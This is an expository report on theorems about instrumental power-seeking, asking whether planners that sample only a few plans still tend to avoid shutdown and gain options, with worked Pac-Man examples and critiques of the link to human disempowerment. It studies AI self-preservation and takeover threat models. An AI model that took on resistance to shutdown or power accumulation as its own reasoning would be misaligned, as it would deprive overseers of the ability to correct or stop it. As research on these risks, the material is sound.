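# Instrumental power-seeking in agents with bounded or sampled planning

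## The question and the concepts it rests on

An agent seeks power instrumentally when it acquires power for the sake of some other goal. People do this with money, which few people want for its own sake but which helps with many plans. Since the late 2000s, researchers have argued that capable artificial agents would likewise treat resources, freedom of action and their own survival as useful for almost any goal. The mathematical versions of this argument describe an agent that compares every plan open to it and carries out the best. No agent can do this outside toy problems. People, chess programs and robots examine a few plans and ignore the rest, so it matters whether the argument still holds when an agent evaluates only some of its plans.

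Turner and Tadepalli (2022) introduce their results in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* with an example from the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man stands in a corridor with a ghost just to his left. If he goes left, he dies at once. If he goes right, he survives and can reach either a cherry or an apple. For simplicity, the game ends there, so it has only three possible outcomes. Pac-Man can have any goal, not just the ordinary score, including a goal for which dying is the best outcome. Someone who knows nothing about the goal should still bet that a perfect planner goes right, because two of the three outcomes lie that way.

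Now suppose that Pac-Man draws two plans at random, compares them and never looks at the others. Does the bet still hold? If it does, he may go right because survival serves his goal, or just because more of the plans he draws lead right.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

The general idea goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. His paper *The basic AI drives* (2008) described tendencies that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, including protecting themselves and acquiring resources. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, explain the reasoning with a system that always takes whichever action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. If the system predicts that its destruction would leave the universe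 with fewer paperclips, it has a strong reason to keep itself running, even if nobody built in a fear of death.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its name and its standard wording. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that certain instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them makes an agent more likely to reach its goal across many final goals and circumstances, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. (A final goal is something the agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something that helps the agent achieve it.) He argues that an agent whose goal extends into the future will often be able to make that goal more likely if it is still around later, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own survival.

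Bostrom's sentence claims both that certain things would help with many goals and that many agents will pursue those things. Thorstad (2026), a critic of the thesis, separates the two claims in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* and thinks the second is much harder to establish. Money would help with many of his own goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

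An agent with bounded planning may also fail to pursue power, even when power would be extremely useful for its only goal, because it never evaluates a plan for getting it. Bostrom partly acknowledges this. He writes that more intelligent agents are more likely, other things equal, to recognise the instrumental values they confront, and he mainly discusses superintelligent agents for that reason.

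### Plans, outcome lotteries and expected utility

Here, a plan specifies what the agent will do at every point where it has a choice. Because the world contains chance events, a plan usually determines only how probable each outcome is. This probability distribution over outcomes is the plan's outcome lottery. The finite set of outcome lotteries open to an agent is its option set, written C. In the simple Pac-Man case, every plan leads to its outcome with certainty, so C has three members: certain death, a certain cherry and a certain apple.

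A utility function u represents the agent's final goal by giving each outcome a number. The expected utility of a lottery x is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

EU(x) = Σ x(o) · u(o), summing over all outcomes o

Suppose death has a utility of 0 for Pac-Man, the cherry 5 and the apple 10. A second ghost patrols the way to the apple, so he reaches it only four times in ten and dies otherwise. Going for the apple then has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, so he does better to take the cherry for a certain 5.

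An expected utility maximiser chooses from C a plan whose lottery has at least as much expected utility as any other. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, stresses that this is a substantive assumption. It allows the agent to rank outcomes in any way, but it fixes what the agent must do to pursue its goals rationally. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the same assumption when they let their agent pick the best of all feasible strategies. They then argue that having more resources is never a drawback, because resources only add to the strategies available. This inference is sound for an agent that is sure to find the best strategy in the larger set, but an agent that considers only a handful of plans may miss it.

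### A measure of power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; conference version 2021) contains the theorem at the centre of the debate. The theorem is about Markov decision processes, a standard model in machine learning. A Markov decision process has finite sets of states and actions, and a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. A reward function R assigns a number to every state, and the agent receives the reward of each state it visits. Rewards are discounted at a rate γ between 0 and 1, so a reward received t steps later is multiplied by γᵗ. A policy prescribes an action in every state. The optimal value V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward that any policy can achieve starting from state s.

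Power, on their account, is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They therefore take many reward functions, ask how well the agent could do by each of them from a given state, and average the answers:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here E is the average over a probability distribution of reward functions. The formula leaves out the current state's reward because the agent is already there and can't change it. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), a sum that grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The factor in front divides by this sum, which turns the total into a weighted average reward per step.

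To apply the formula to Pac-Man, we draw each state's reward independently and uniformly from the range 0 to 1. Once dead, Pac-Man stays dead and collects the same reward forever, so the POWER of the dead state is the average reward, 1/2. At a fork where he can step to the cherry or the apple and remain there, he chooses the one with the larger reward. The larger of two such draws averages 2/3, so his POWER at the fork is 2/3. With m such end states in reach, his POWER would be m/(m + 1), so more options mean more POWER, though the tenth adds far less than the second. These results rely on the V* in the formula, which is the value for an agent that always picks the best end state.

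The measure depends on which reward functions go into the average. If every one of them rewards only being dead, the dead state is the most powerful by this measure. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a way to say that survival brings more power than death without choosing a distribution that guarantees this result.

Moving to the state with more POWER is not always optimal. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment in which one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the second move is optimal for most reward functions, with probability 2/3 compared with 1/3 for the first. Their theorem about what optimal agents tend to do therefore needs a separate proof from the results about which states have more POWER.

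### Orbits and the counting step

They use the orbit of a utility function, which is the set of functions you get by rearranging its values among the outcomes in every possible way. With three outcomes and utilities of 10, 5 and 0, the orbit contains six functions.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome | Pac-Man goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death | Left |
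| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | Right |

Survival is best under four of the six utility functions. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry in the first row, where death is worth 10, gives the third row, where Pac-Man goes right for the cherry. Swapping death and the apple instead gives the last row, where he goes right for the apple. The second row likewise yields the fourth and fifth. Each utility function that makes death best therefore corresponds to two that make survival best, and these pairs don't overlap.

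The general argument replaces the three outcomes with two sets of options, a smaller one A and a larger one B. B contains a copy of A if some exchange of outcomes, which swaps certain pairs and leaves the rest alone, turns every option in A into an option in B. (The exchange must also leave the other options in C unchanged, or at least not affect the comparison.) If the best option in A beats everything in B under some utility function, swapping the utilities in line with the exchange reverses the result. B then contains options worth as much as A's were, while A's options take the values of their counterparts in B, which were all lower than the value of A's best option. Different utility functions remain different after the swap, so each function that favours A has its own partner that favours B, and at least as many functions favour B as favour A.

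"Most" has a technical meaning here. An agent chooses B over A for most utility functions if, for every utility function, at least as many members of its orbit put B strictly ahead as put A strictly ahead. This is weaker than the everyday meaning because it allows a tie. If B also contains an option outside its copy of A that is the uniquely best choice for some goal, then the agent does not also choose A over B for most utility functions. Turner and colleagues state the result for probability distributions over reward functions, whose orbits they form the same way, and a single known reward function is a special case.

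In 2021 they could guarantee only this "at least half", and they asked whether a greater imbalance in options would produce a greater imbalance in goals. Turner and Tadepalli later proved that it does. If B contains n copies of A, then at least n times as many members of each orbit favour B as favour A. In the Pac-Man case n is 2, which gives the ratio of four to two. If going right opened up 500 copies of what lies on the left, the ratio would be at least 500 to 1. These ratios count each permutation once, however likely a real agent is to have that goal, and critics have emphasised this.

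In this report, a tendency is a choice that a decision rule makes under most permutations of its utility function, and an incentive is a gain, by the agent's own utility function, from making that choice. A perfect planner's tendencies match its incentives, because it goes right only when nothing on the left is better by its own utility function. Other agents can have a tendency without the matching incentive. A Pac-Man who picks one of the three outcomes blindly ends up with a fruit two times in three, whatever his goal. He would do so even if he cared only about dying, which would give him an incentive to avoid the fruit.

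### What the theorem assumes

Turner and colleagues prove their results for finite environments, and the agent in their model always knows which state it is in. They note that in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of the state.

The environment also has to contain the right symmetry. The theorems that hold at every discount rate require the options after one action to contain an exact copy of the options after the other, step by step, a condition that the paper calls hard to satisfy. A second group of theorems covers agents that care only about long-run average reward, the limiting case in which γ equals 1. For these, only the states or cycles of states in which the agent could finally settle have to match. Spatially regular environments often meet this weaker condition. If a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, for example, the places where it could settle fall into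 three matching sets, one per room. Irregular randomness in the environment's behavior can break the match.

The paper's treatment of Pac-Man uses the long-run version. In the full game, going left leads to a "game over" state that nothing can follow, while the other directions lead to thousands of patterns in which the player could settle. For most reward functions, a long-run optimiser will not end up in any one given resting state. Being dead is a resting state that cuts off all the others, so such an agent tends to avoid it altogether. The same reasoning covers shutdown, which designers often represent as a state with no exit. The result is weaker for resting states that the agent can leave. A robot could idle for ever in the middle of a room, for example, and the result implies only that it tends not to settle on that particular spot. It may still pause there on its way to somewhere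 else.

The assumption that matters most for a bounded planner is optimality: the theorem describes policies that no other policy could beat. Turner and colleagues concede that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. They expected their main conclusions to extend to suboptimal agents but left the proof to later work, and they say that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

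### How a planner can be bounded

The idea that real decision-makers settle for less than the optimum is much older than this literature. It owes most to Herbert Simon, the economist and political scientist, who argued that organisms with limited information and computing power take an option that is good enough rather than search for the best one. He called this satisficing. Turner and Tadepalli cite his 1956 article *Rational choice and the structure of the environment* for the concept, and they study a simple version of satisficing alongside several other imperfect decision rules.

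Holding the goal fixed shows the different ways a planner can fall short of the ideal. In the first row of the table, death is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, so a perfect planner chooses death.

A satisficer has a fixed threshold and picks at random among the options that reach it. With a threshold of 3, both death and the cherry qualify, and the agent chooses each half the time. Such an agent is bounded in how much value it demands, though it may know the value of every option.

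Noisy choice is usually modeled as Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(u/T), where u is the option's expected utility and T is a "temperature". At a temperature of 1, Pac-Man dies with probability 0.993, and at a very high temperature he chooses almost at random. This agent, too, takes every option into account.

A best-of-k planner draws k options at random from the option set, with repeats allowed, and takes the one with the highest expected utility. With k = 2, the chance of drawing death at least once is 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, and he chooses it whenever he draws it. Otherwise he takes the cherry (3/9) or, if he has drawn the apple twice, the apple (1/9). So he survives four times in nine only because he didn't draw death, which his own utility function ranks higher. As k grows, he approaches a perfect planner. This example also assumes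 that each option is equally likely to be drawn. In general, a planner has a proposal distribution, the probability with which each plan comes up for evaluation, and it need not be uniform.

The last kind of bound is a short look-ahead. Suppose Pac-Man considers every move but looks only one step ahead, and an empty corridor is worth 0. Death is one step away and the fruit is further off. On the third row of the table, where the cherry is worth 10 and death 5, he goes left and dies, because the 5 is the only reward within one step. Examining more first moves would not help him. In the model of Turner and colleagues, a discount rate of 0 has a similar effect, since the agent then cares only about the reward of the next state and gets no benefit from the options beyond it.

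These bounds can occur together. For example, a planner that samples a few short plans and chooses noisily among them has three. Most of the dispute concerns the sampling planner. Turner and Tadepalli hold that such planners still tend to seek power. Thorstad and, more mildly, Tarsney doubt that results of this kind predict much about any actual agent. On a third view, limited search is itself a protection, because an agent that examines few plans will seldom find one that leads to great power. These views differ on which plans get sampled, how much options are worth to an agent that cannot examine them all, and how far ahead the agent looks.

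## The case that planners who sample still tend to seek power

Turner and Tadepalli noticed that the swapping argument for a perfect planner depends little on optimality. It requires Pac-Man's choice to follow the utilities when they move, so that if he was going to choose death, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes him choose the cherry instead. A perfect planner meets this condition, but so does a noisy planner, a careless one, or even one that always picks the worst outcome it can find. They call this property retargetability and argue that it produces the tendency to seek power whether or not the agent is optimal.

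Tarsney lists Turner and Tadepalli's result among several "power-seeking theorems", along with those of Benson-Tilsen and Soares and of Turner and colleagues. The two earlier results describe agents that find the best plan. If Turner and Tadepalli are right, an agent that looks at two plans out of thousands can have the same tendency, so it isn't enough to object that real agents never optimise.

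### Retargetable decision rules

A decision rule takes a utility function u and returns p(X | u), the probability that the agent chooses an option from a set X. Let A be the set of options available without power, such as death on the left of the corridor, and let B be the set of options that require power, such as the two fruits on the right. A utility function "favours" B if it makes the agent more likely to choose from B than from A. For example, a planner that samples might choose from B with probability 5/9 and from A with probability 4/9.

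A rule is simply retargetable from A to B if a single permutation turns every utility function that favours A into one that favours B. If so, each orbit contains at least as many utility functions that favour B as favour A.

A rule that makes Pac-Man go left whatever his utilities are fails this test, because no permutation will make him go right. If he picks one of the three outcomes blindly, he passes trivially, because B is already the more likely result under every utility function. The input doesn't have to be a utility function. Turner and Tadepalli describe a rule whose input is a number from 1 to 6, under which Pac-Man dies if the number is 1 and survives otherwise. Swapping 1 with any other number saves him, and he survives on five of the six settings.

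To get more than "at least as many", they define a stronger property. A rule is n-fold retargetable from A to B if, for each orbit, there are n permutations that each turn every utility function favouring A into one favouring B. Each new utility function must be one that the agent could have, which matters only if the designers have ruled some out in advance. Two different permutations must also never produce the same result when applied to utility functions that favour A, even if they start from different functions.

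Their central result, Theorem 3.6, is that if a rule is n-fold retargetable from A to B, then in every orbit at least n times as many utility functions favour B as favour A. To prove this, suppose that m members of an orbit favour A. Applying one of the n permutations to them gives m distinct utility functions that favour B, because a permutation never sends two different functions to the same function. No two of the permutations produce the same function from these members, so the orbit has at least n × m members that favour B.

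Therefore, at least n/(n + 1) of the elements in every orbit make B at least as likely as A. With 500 permutations, that is 99.8 percent. The proof does not use expected utility or the number of plans the agent examined.

The count fails without the requirement about collisions, as a contrived function from Turner and Tadepalli shows. Death, the cherry and the apple have utilities 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Read as a decision rule, the function has Pac-Man choose death if the utilities are (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) or (3, 2, 1), in that order of outcomes, and a fruit otherwise. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry redirects him to a fruit in all three cases, and so does swapping those of death and the apple. The orbit still splits three to three, not the two to one or more that two working permutations might suggest, because both swaps lead to the same three utility functions and counting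 them separately counts each function twice.

### The result for a best-of-k planner

Theorem 3.6 applies to a planner only if its decision rule is retargetable, which depends on the planner's options. Turner and Tadepalli prove in Proposition A.11 that a best-of-k planner meets this requirement under the following conditions.

Let C be a finite set of options, and let A and B be subsets of C. Suppose B contains n copies of A, meaning there are n exchanges of outcomes, φ₁ to φₙ, that each map C onto itself. Each φᵢ turns A into a copy Bᵢ inside B and leaves the other copies unchanged. The planner draws k options independently and uniformly from C and picks the best, breaking ties at random. Then for every utility function and every k, at least n times as many members of its orbit favour B as favour A. The result also holds for probability distributions over utility functions.

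Suppose going left leads to outcomes a and b, while going right leads to c, d, e and f. One exchange swaps a with c and b with d. Another swaps a with e and b with f. The first doesn't move e or f, and the second doesn't move c or d, so the right contains two copies of the left and n is 2. Adding a fifth outcome on the right would not change n, because each copy needs two outcomes.

The argument depends on finding copies of options, and counting plans can't replace that. Suppose Pac-Man can die for certain on the left or choose between two gambles on the right. One gamble gives him the cherry with probability 0.3 and the apple with probability 0.7, and the other reverses these probabilities. The right has twice as many plans, but neither gamble is a copy of a certain outcome. Now let the three utilities be 10, 9 and 0. If death is worth 9, the better gamble has an expected utility of 0.7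 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so death is still the best option. Death is therefore best whenever it is worth 10 or 9, which is four of the six permutations. A perfect planner goes left in all four. A planner that draws two options with replacement goes left with probability 5/9 in each of the four, because that is its chance of drawing death at least once. In most permutations, then, both planners are more likely to choose death than the side with more plans.

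Each exchange must map C onto itself, so the rest of the option set matters too. Suppose Pac-Man also has a plan that leads to death or the apple with equal probability. Exchanging death and the cherry turns it into a plan that leads to the cherry or the apple with equal probability. If he has no such plan, the exchange doesn't map C onto itself and the proposition doesn't apply.

### Why the proof needs uniform draws

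The proof begins by relabelling outcomes. Suppose death is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0. If Pac-Man samples death and the apple, he picks death. If death and the cherry are then swapped in both his utility function and the sample, the cherry is worth 10, the sample contains the cherry and the apple, and he picks the cherry.

The same holds for every sample, including samples of lotteries. Relabelling the outcomes in both a lottery and the utility function only reorders the terms in the expected utility, so the sum stays the same and the winning option, once relabelled, still wins.

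It remains to check how often each sample comes up, and here the proof uses uniformity. If C has N options and the draws are uniform, every sequence of k draws has probability 1/Nᵏ. An exchange that maps C onto itself turns each of these sequences into another one, and the two are equally probable. Averaging over all sequences gives

p(A | u) = p(Bᵢ | φᵢu)

where φᵢu is the utility function after the exchange. For Pac-Man with two draws, death has a probability of 5/9 before the exchange and the cherry has a probability of 5/9 after it. If death came up more often than the cherry in his draws, these probabilities could differ and the proof would break down at this step.

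The next step uses only the fact that the agent is at least as likely to choose from a set as from any part of it. Suppose that u favours A. Then:

p(B | φᵢu) ≥ p(Bᵢ | φᵢu) = p(A | u) > p(B | u) ≥ p(Bᵢ | u) = p(A | φᵢu)

Both "≥" steps hold because Bᵢ is part of B. Both "=" steps follow from the symmetry above, since applying an exchange twice restores the original labels. The ">" step holds because we assumed that u favours A. The first term in the chain is therefore greater than the last, which means that φᵢu favours B and the exchange has redirected the planner from A to B.

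The two exchanges also always produce different utility functions. Applying φ₁ gives the copy B₁ the probability that A used to have, which is more than all of B had and therefore more than the other copy, B₂, had. Since φ₁ leaves the probability of B₂ unchanged, B₁ is then likelier than B₂. Likewise, B₂ is likelier than B₁ after φ₂. No single utility function can produce both orderings. The rule is therefore n-fold retargetable, and the result follows from the counting argument.

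### What the probabilities look like

For options with certain outcomes, a simple formula gives the planner's choice probabilities. Suppose there are N outcomes, all with different utilities, and rank them from 1 for the best to N for the worst. The planner ends up with the outcome of rank r if every draw has rank r or worse but not every draw is strictly worse. N − r + 1 outcomes have rank r or worse, and N − r are strictly worse. So

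P(rank r) = ((N − r + 1)ᵏ − (N − r)ᵏ) / Nᵏ

The same calculation appears in research on language models, where best-of-N sampling means drawing several responses and returning the one with the highest score. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) proves a more general formula that allows some responses to be more likely than others. This formula reduces to the one above when all responses are equally likely and no two have the same score.

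With three outcomes and two draws, the formula gives the same 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 as before. Pac-Man's chance of surviving is 1 minus the probability of death. Each of the three middle columns below covers two of the six permutations.

| Plans drawn | Death is best | Death is second | Death is worst | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.667 | 0.889 | 0.667 |
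| 3 | 0.296 | 0.741 | 0.963 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.017 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| Perfect planner | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.667 |

With two draws, Pac-Man is more likely to survive than to die under four of the six permutations, the same four under which a perfect planner survives. With one draw, he is more likely to survive under all six, including those that rank death highest.

The effect is larger when survival opens up more outcomes. Suppose there are 1,000 outcomes, one of which is death, and Pac-Man ranks death first. He survives if none of his k draws is death, which has probability 0.999ᵏ. This probability is about 0.90 with 100 draws and stays above one half up to 692 draws. If death is only his second choice, he never takes it more than about a quarter of the time, however many plans he draws. So every permutation favours survival up to 692 draws, and 999 in every 1,000 do from 693 onwards.

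The number n in the theorem is therefore a lower bound, and a planner that draws few plans can be well above it. We can check this in the example with two outcomes on the left and four on the right, where n is 2. The two left-hand outcomes can occupy 15 different pairs of ranks, and each pair accounts for the same number of permutations.

- With one draw, all 15 favour the right.
- With two draws, 13 favour the right, one favours the left and one is a tie.
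- With three draws, 12 favour the right and three favour the left.
- With four or more, ten favour the right and five favour the left, which is exactly the guaranteed two to one.

By this count, drawing fewer plans makes the tendency more widespread, but the count doesn't measure the size of the difference. A planner that draws one plan goes right with probability 2/3 under every goal, while a perfect planner goes right with certainty under two-thirds of the goals.

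The average in the last column of Pac-Man's table is the same in every row because death occupies each rank equally often across an orbit. The planner always chooses something, so the probabilities of the N ranks add up to 1. Death's average probability is therefore 1/N and survival's is (N − 1)/N, whatever the value of k. Drawing more plans only makes the choice depend more closely on the goal. Survival becomes less likely under the goals that rank death first and, on balance, more likely under the others, and these changes cancel out in the average.

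If an agent draws plans uniformly and their outcomes are certain, then on average over the orbit it is as likely to end up with power when it examines only a few plans as when it examines them all. This is probably the most useful thing to know about uniform sampling, because it answers the objection to Turner and Tadepalli that examining fewer plans makes an agent less prone to end up with power. Anyone who thinks a small sample holds an agent back needs a different reason, such as draws that are not uniform.

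A small sample can even keep an agent running when its designers want it to shut down. Suppose they give it a goal that ranks shutdown first among 1,000 outcomes, and it samples 100 plans. About nine times in ten, none of those plans leads to shutdown, so the agent stays on. This is hardly power-seeking in the ordinary sense, since the agent would have preferred to shut down.

### Other rules that depend on expected utility

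Turner and Tadepalli's Theorem A.13 covers best-of-k planners and every other rule whose probabilities depend only on the options' expected utilities and the number of options. If B contains n copies of A, through exchanges that map C onto itself, then the number of permutations under which any such rule favours B is at least n times the number under which it favours A.

The reason is the symmetry used in the best-of-k proof. Relabelling the lotteries and the utility function together leaves every expected utility unchanged, so a rule that depends only on expected utilities must choose each relabelled lottery with the same probability as the original. A best-of-k planner with uniform draws follows such a rule, because it treats options with equal expected utility alike.

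The theorem covers some strange agents. An agent that looks for the plan with an expected utility closest to 7 tends to seek power, and so does an agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to satisfice or to draw two plans and take the better one. An agent that minimises its utility also tends to seek power. A Pac-Man that minimises utility dies only if death has the lowest utility, which is true in two of the six permutations, so he survives in the other four.

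Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the theorem by comparing four rules on the six permutations of 10, 5 and 0. The table gives the chance of survival under each rule.

| Rule | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise utility | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimise utility | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Boltzmann choice, temperature 1 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Satisficing, threshold 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

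Every row again averages 2/3. These rules distinguish between outcomes only by their utilities, so each outcome gets a third of the total probability over the whole orbit.

At a temperature of 1, Boltzmann choice is almost the same as maximising, because a gap of 5 units of utility makes the better option about 148 times as likely as the worse one. Raising the temperature has much the same effect as drawing fewer plans. Above a temperature of about 10.4, Pac-Man is more likely to survive than to die even if death is his best outcome, so all six permutations of the utilities favour survival.

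The satisficer is a weaker example than the paper suggests. According to the comparison's caption, two-thirds of the permutations strictly favour survival under each rule. This is correct for the other three rules, but by the paper's own numbers only two of the six permutations strictly favour survival for the satisficer. In the other four, death and one of the fruits both reach the threshold, so the satisficer favours neither death nor survival. The theorem still holds, because it requires only that at least twice as many permutations favour survival as favour death, and none favour death.

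The result also depends on the threshold. If the threshold is above 5 but no higher than 10, only the best outcome qualifies, so the satisficer behaves like a perfect planner, with four permutations favouring survival and two favouring death. If the threshold is 0 or lower, every outcome qualifies, so the agent chooses at random and all six permutations favour survival. The proposition also covers quantilizers that start from a uniform base distribution.

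### Why useful agents might be retargetable

These theorems show what follows if a decision rule is retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli also argue that we should expect real systems to be retargetable, because developers want training methods that work for many tasks. A method that could produce only room-cleaning robots would be much less useful than one that could produce a room cleaner or a gardener, depending on the reward function. If changing the reward changes what the trained agent brings about, the training method is retargetable. On this account, retargetability is a property of the process that trains the power-seeking agent.

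They also speculate that more impressive algorithms are often impressive because people can redirect them from one kind of outcome to another, and they illustrate this with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. If so, progress in AI should strengthen the tendency to seek power. Writing in 2022, they explained that the agents of the day were harmless because they could not learn sequences of actions as complicated as avoiding deactivation. No reward function could therefore redirect those agents towards outcomes that required them to avoid it.

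One of Turner and Tadepalli's proofs concerns an agent that learns by trial and error. It has five actions, each with a fixed but unknown reward, and it gets 100 trials. On each trial it takes the action that looks best so far, except that with a small probability ε it explores another one. A single try is enough to learn an action's reward. After training, the agent always takes the action with the highest estimated reward. Turner and Tadepalli show that it ends up choosing the best action with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰, which is about 0.92 if ε is 0.1. They conclude that training is 4-fold retargetable from any one action to the other four.

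This extends the result from planners that are given the value of each option to agents that have to discover it, but it is weaker evidence about agents that examine only a small part of their options. A hundred trials are usually enough to find the best of five actions, so this learner is close to a perfect planner by the end. The proof relies on the learner being that close, whereas the best-of-k result holds even for a single draw.

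Turner and Tadepalli also conjecture that, under fairly mild conditions, if a procedure improves the longer it runs and would eventually settle on a rule with the tendency to seek power, it already has that tendency after some finite time. Their example is value iteration, a standard algorithm that repeatedly corrects its estimate of how good each state is until the estimates lead to an optimal policy. They have not proved the conjecture, and it doesn't specify how long the procedure has to run.

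They list some cases in which their results would not be alarming. People might want the agent to have the power, as with a robot mapmaker that protects itself from being switched off while it does what its owners want. The decision rule might not be retargetable, or it might be retargetable over actions but not over their outcomes.

Whether an agent tends to stay alive can depend on whether its utility function scores actions or outcomes. Suppose an agent has five possible first moves and only one keeps it alive. If its utility function scores the moves themselves, the agent tends to die, because four of the five are fatal. If it scores outcomes, and most outcomes can be reached only through the safe move, a perfect planner tends to make that move. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying, but also less useful in practice, because people who give an agent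 a task usually care about the result.

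## The case that the theorems predict little about any actual agent

Suppose the counting argument is right, and Pac-Man survives under most permutations of his utilities whether he compares two plans or all of them. To forecast what a real system will do, we would still need to know which goals it is likely to have, how much power those goals call for, and what counts as power in its situation. Several philosophers argue that the theorems leave these questions open, and Turner himself has become more cautious about what the theorems show. Most of the objections also apply to planners that sample, though sampling weakens some and strengthens others.

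### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity

Thorstad criticizes an argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Carlsmith holds that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. He also holds that agents with the goals people intended will be much harder to build than agents that only look good enough to deploy. On his account, some of the faulty agents will seek power over people, and this will escalate until all humanity is disempowered, which would be an existential catastrophe.

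This argument depends on what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that there are things a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power. It isn't enough that many agents would pursue power to some degree. Most people want a salary, but very few want to control the world, and for most people who don't, expecting to fail isn't the only reason.

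The theorems bear most directly on shutdown, and Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, thinks this supports a different premise. If an agent is already trying to disempower humanity, a tendency to resist shutdown helps explain why people can't just switch it off, but not why it would try to disempower them. Turner and colleagues do conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they offer no extended argument. Power in their sense is also just the ability to achieve one's goals, so an agent could seek it to save the whales. Thorstad finds the same gap in Turner and Tadepalli's later result.

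Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the general point and grant that AI systems might want power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction. Similarly, a state can seek power without destroying every rival, perhaps because it gives some weight to the welfare of people in other countries.

Tarsney replies that precise probabilities hardly matter, since a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. He agrees, though, that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. In a group of friends who would each accept any pizza topping another suggested, every friend has complete power over the order. He expects power to become at least partly competitive once agents want different things and won't defer to each other, and he leaves the exact conditions to later work.

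None of this depends on optimal planning. The gap may even be wider for a best-of-k planner. If Pac-Man goes right only because he happened to sample plans that lead there, he may not be willing to give up anything to get there, let alone harm anyone.

Thorstad also doubts that the threat would remain after a simple technical fix. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and can only do something harmless there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorem implies that the agent tends to enter it. Designers would then have an easy way to make agents safe. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much alike and value them alike. Thorstad has some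 sympathy with this reply, but accepting it means abandoning the way of counting states that made shutdown look unlikely.

The reply also fails for some planners that sample. Suppose Pac-Man can reach 998 Dreamland states, the cherry or the apple, and he draws 100 of these 1,000 options uniformly. He draws neither fruit with probability 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 0.82, and then enters Dreamland even if he sees that its states are all alike and would prefer either fruit. He avoids this problem only if his sampler treats the Dreamland states as one option.

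### Counting every permutation equally

Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that they count every permutation equally, although real goals are not equally likely. Counting them equally lets Turner and colleagues state a result without first determining how likely each goal is, even for an agent whose reward function we know.

If we know an agent's reward function, we can check directly what it favours. An agent maximises its own utility function, not permutations of it, which is why Thorstad calls the permutations motivationally inert. He thinks the best way to make them relevant is to read the theorem as a claim about luck. On this reading, an agent that wants to be shut down could easily have ended up with a permuted utility function if its design or training had been slightly different, so people who train many such agents should expect many to avoid shutdown.

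Thorstad doubts that agents who are reasonably good at learning values could easily have had a permutation of the values they have. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers gives the values of a robber, but he doesn't think he could easily have had them. If the options also include blackmailing her, at −150, and murdering her, at −500, then the best option under most permutations is a crime, but adding these options hardly makes him more likely to be a criminal. He adds in his 2024 paper that we want to know what will happen given the choices that designers actually make. A theorem that assumes nothing about those choices shows at most that designers should use some judgement.

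People who worry about power-seeking can answer that designers may use their judgement and still fail to give an agent the goals they intended. Tarsney describes the usual case for this, which combines the difficulty of instilling intended goals with the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's view that intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. Tarsney defends neither premise, and says he has given no argument that real agents' goals will be close to random. Thorstad's street-crossing example doesn't settle the matter either, because it relies on a comparison between training an AI system and raising a human.

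The objection is weaker against a planner that examines few plans. Suppose that training makes death Pac-Man's best outcome nine times in ten and his second-best outcome otherwise. A perfect planner then survives only 10 percent of the time, even though survival is best under four of the six permutations. A planner that draws two plans survives 0.9 × 4/9 + 0.1 × 6/9 of the time, or about 47 percent, and one that draws a single plan survives 67 percent of the time. So the fewer plans an agent draws, the less its behaviour depends on how probable each goal is and the more it depends on whether every plan is equally likely to be drawn.

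### Drawing the goals at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants for the sake of argument what Thorstad denies. He treats an agent's desires as a random draw from all possible desires and asks what the agent would then be likely to do. The agent, Sia, has a function that assigns every possible world a number for how well it satisfies her desires. Gallow assumes that this number has the same expected value for every world, that it is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it, and that the numbers for different worlds are independent of one another.

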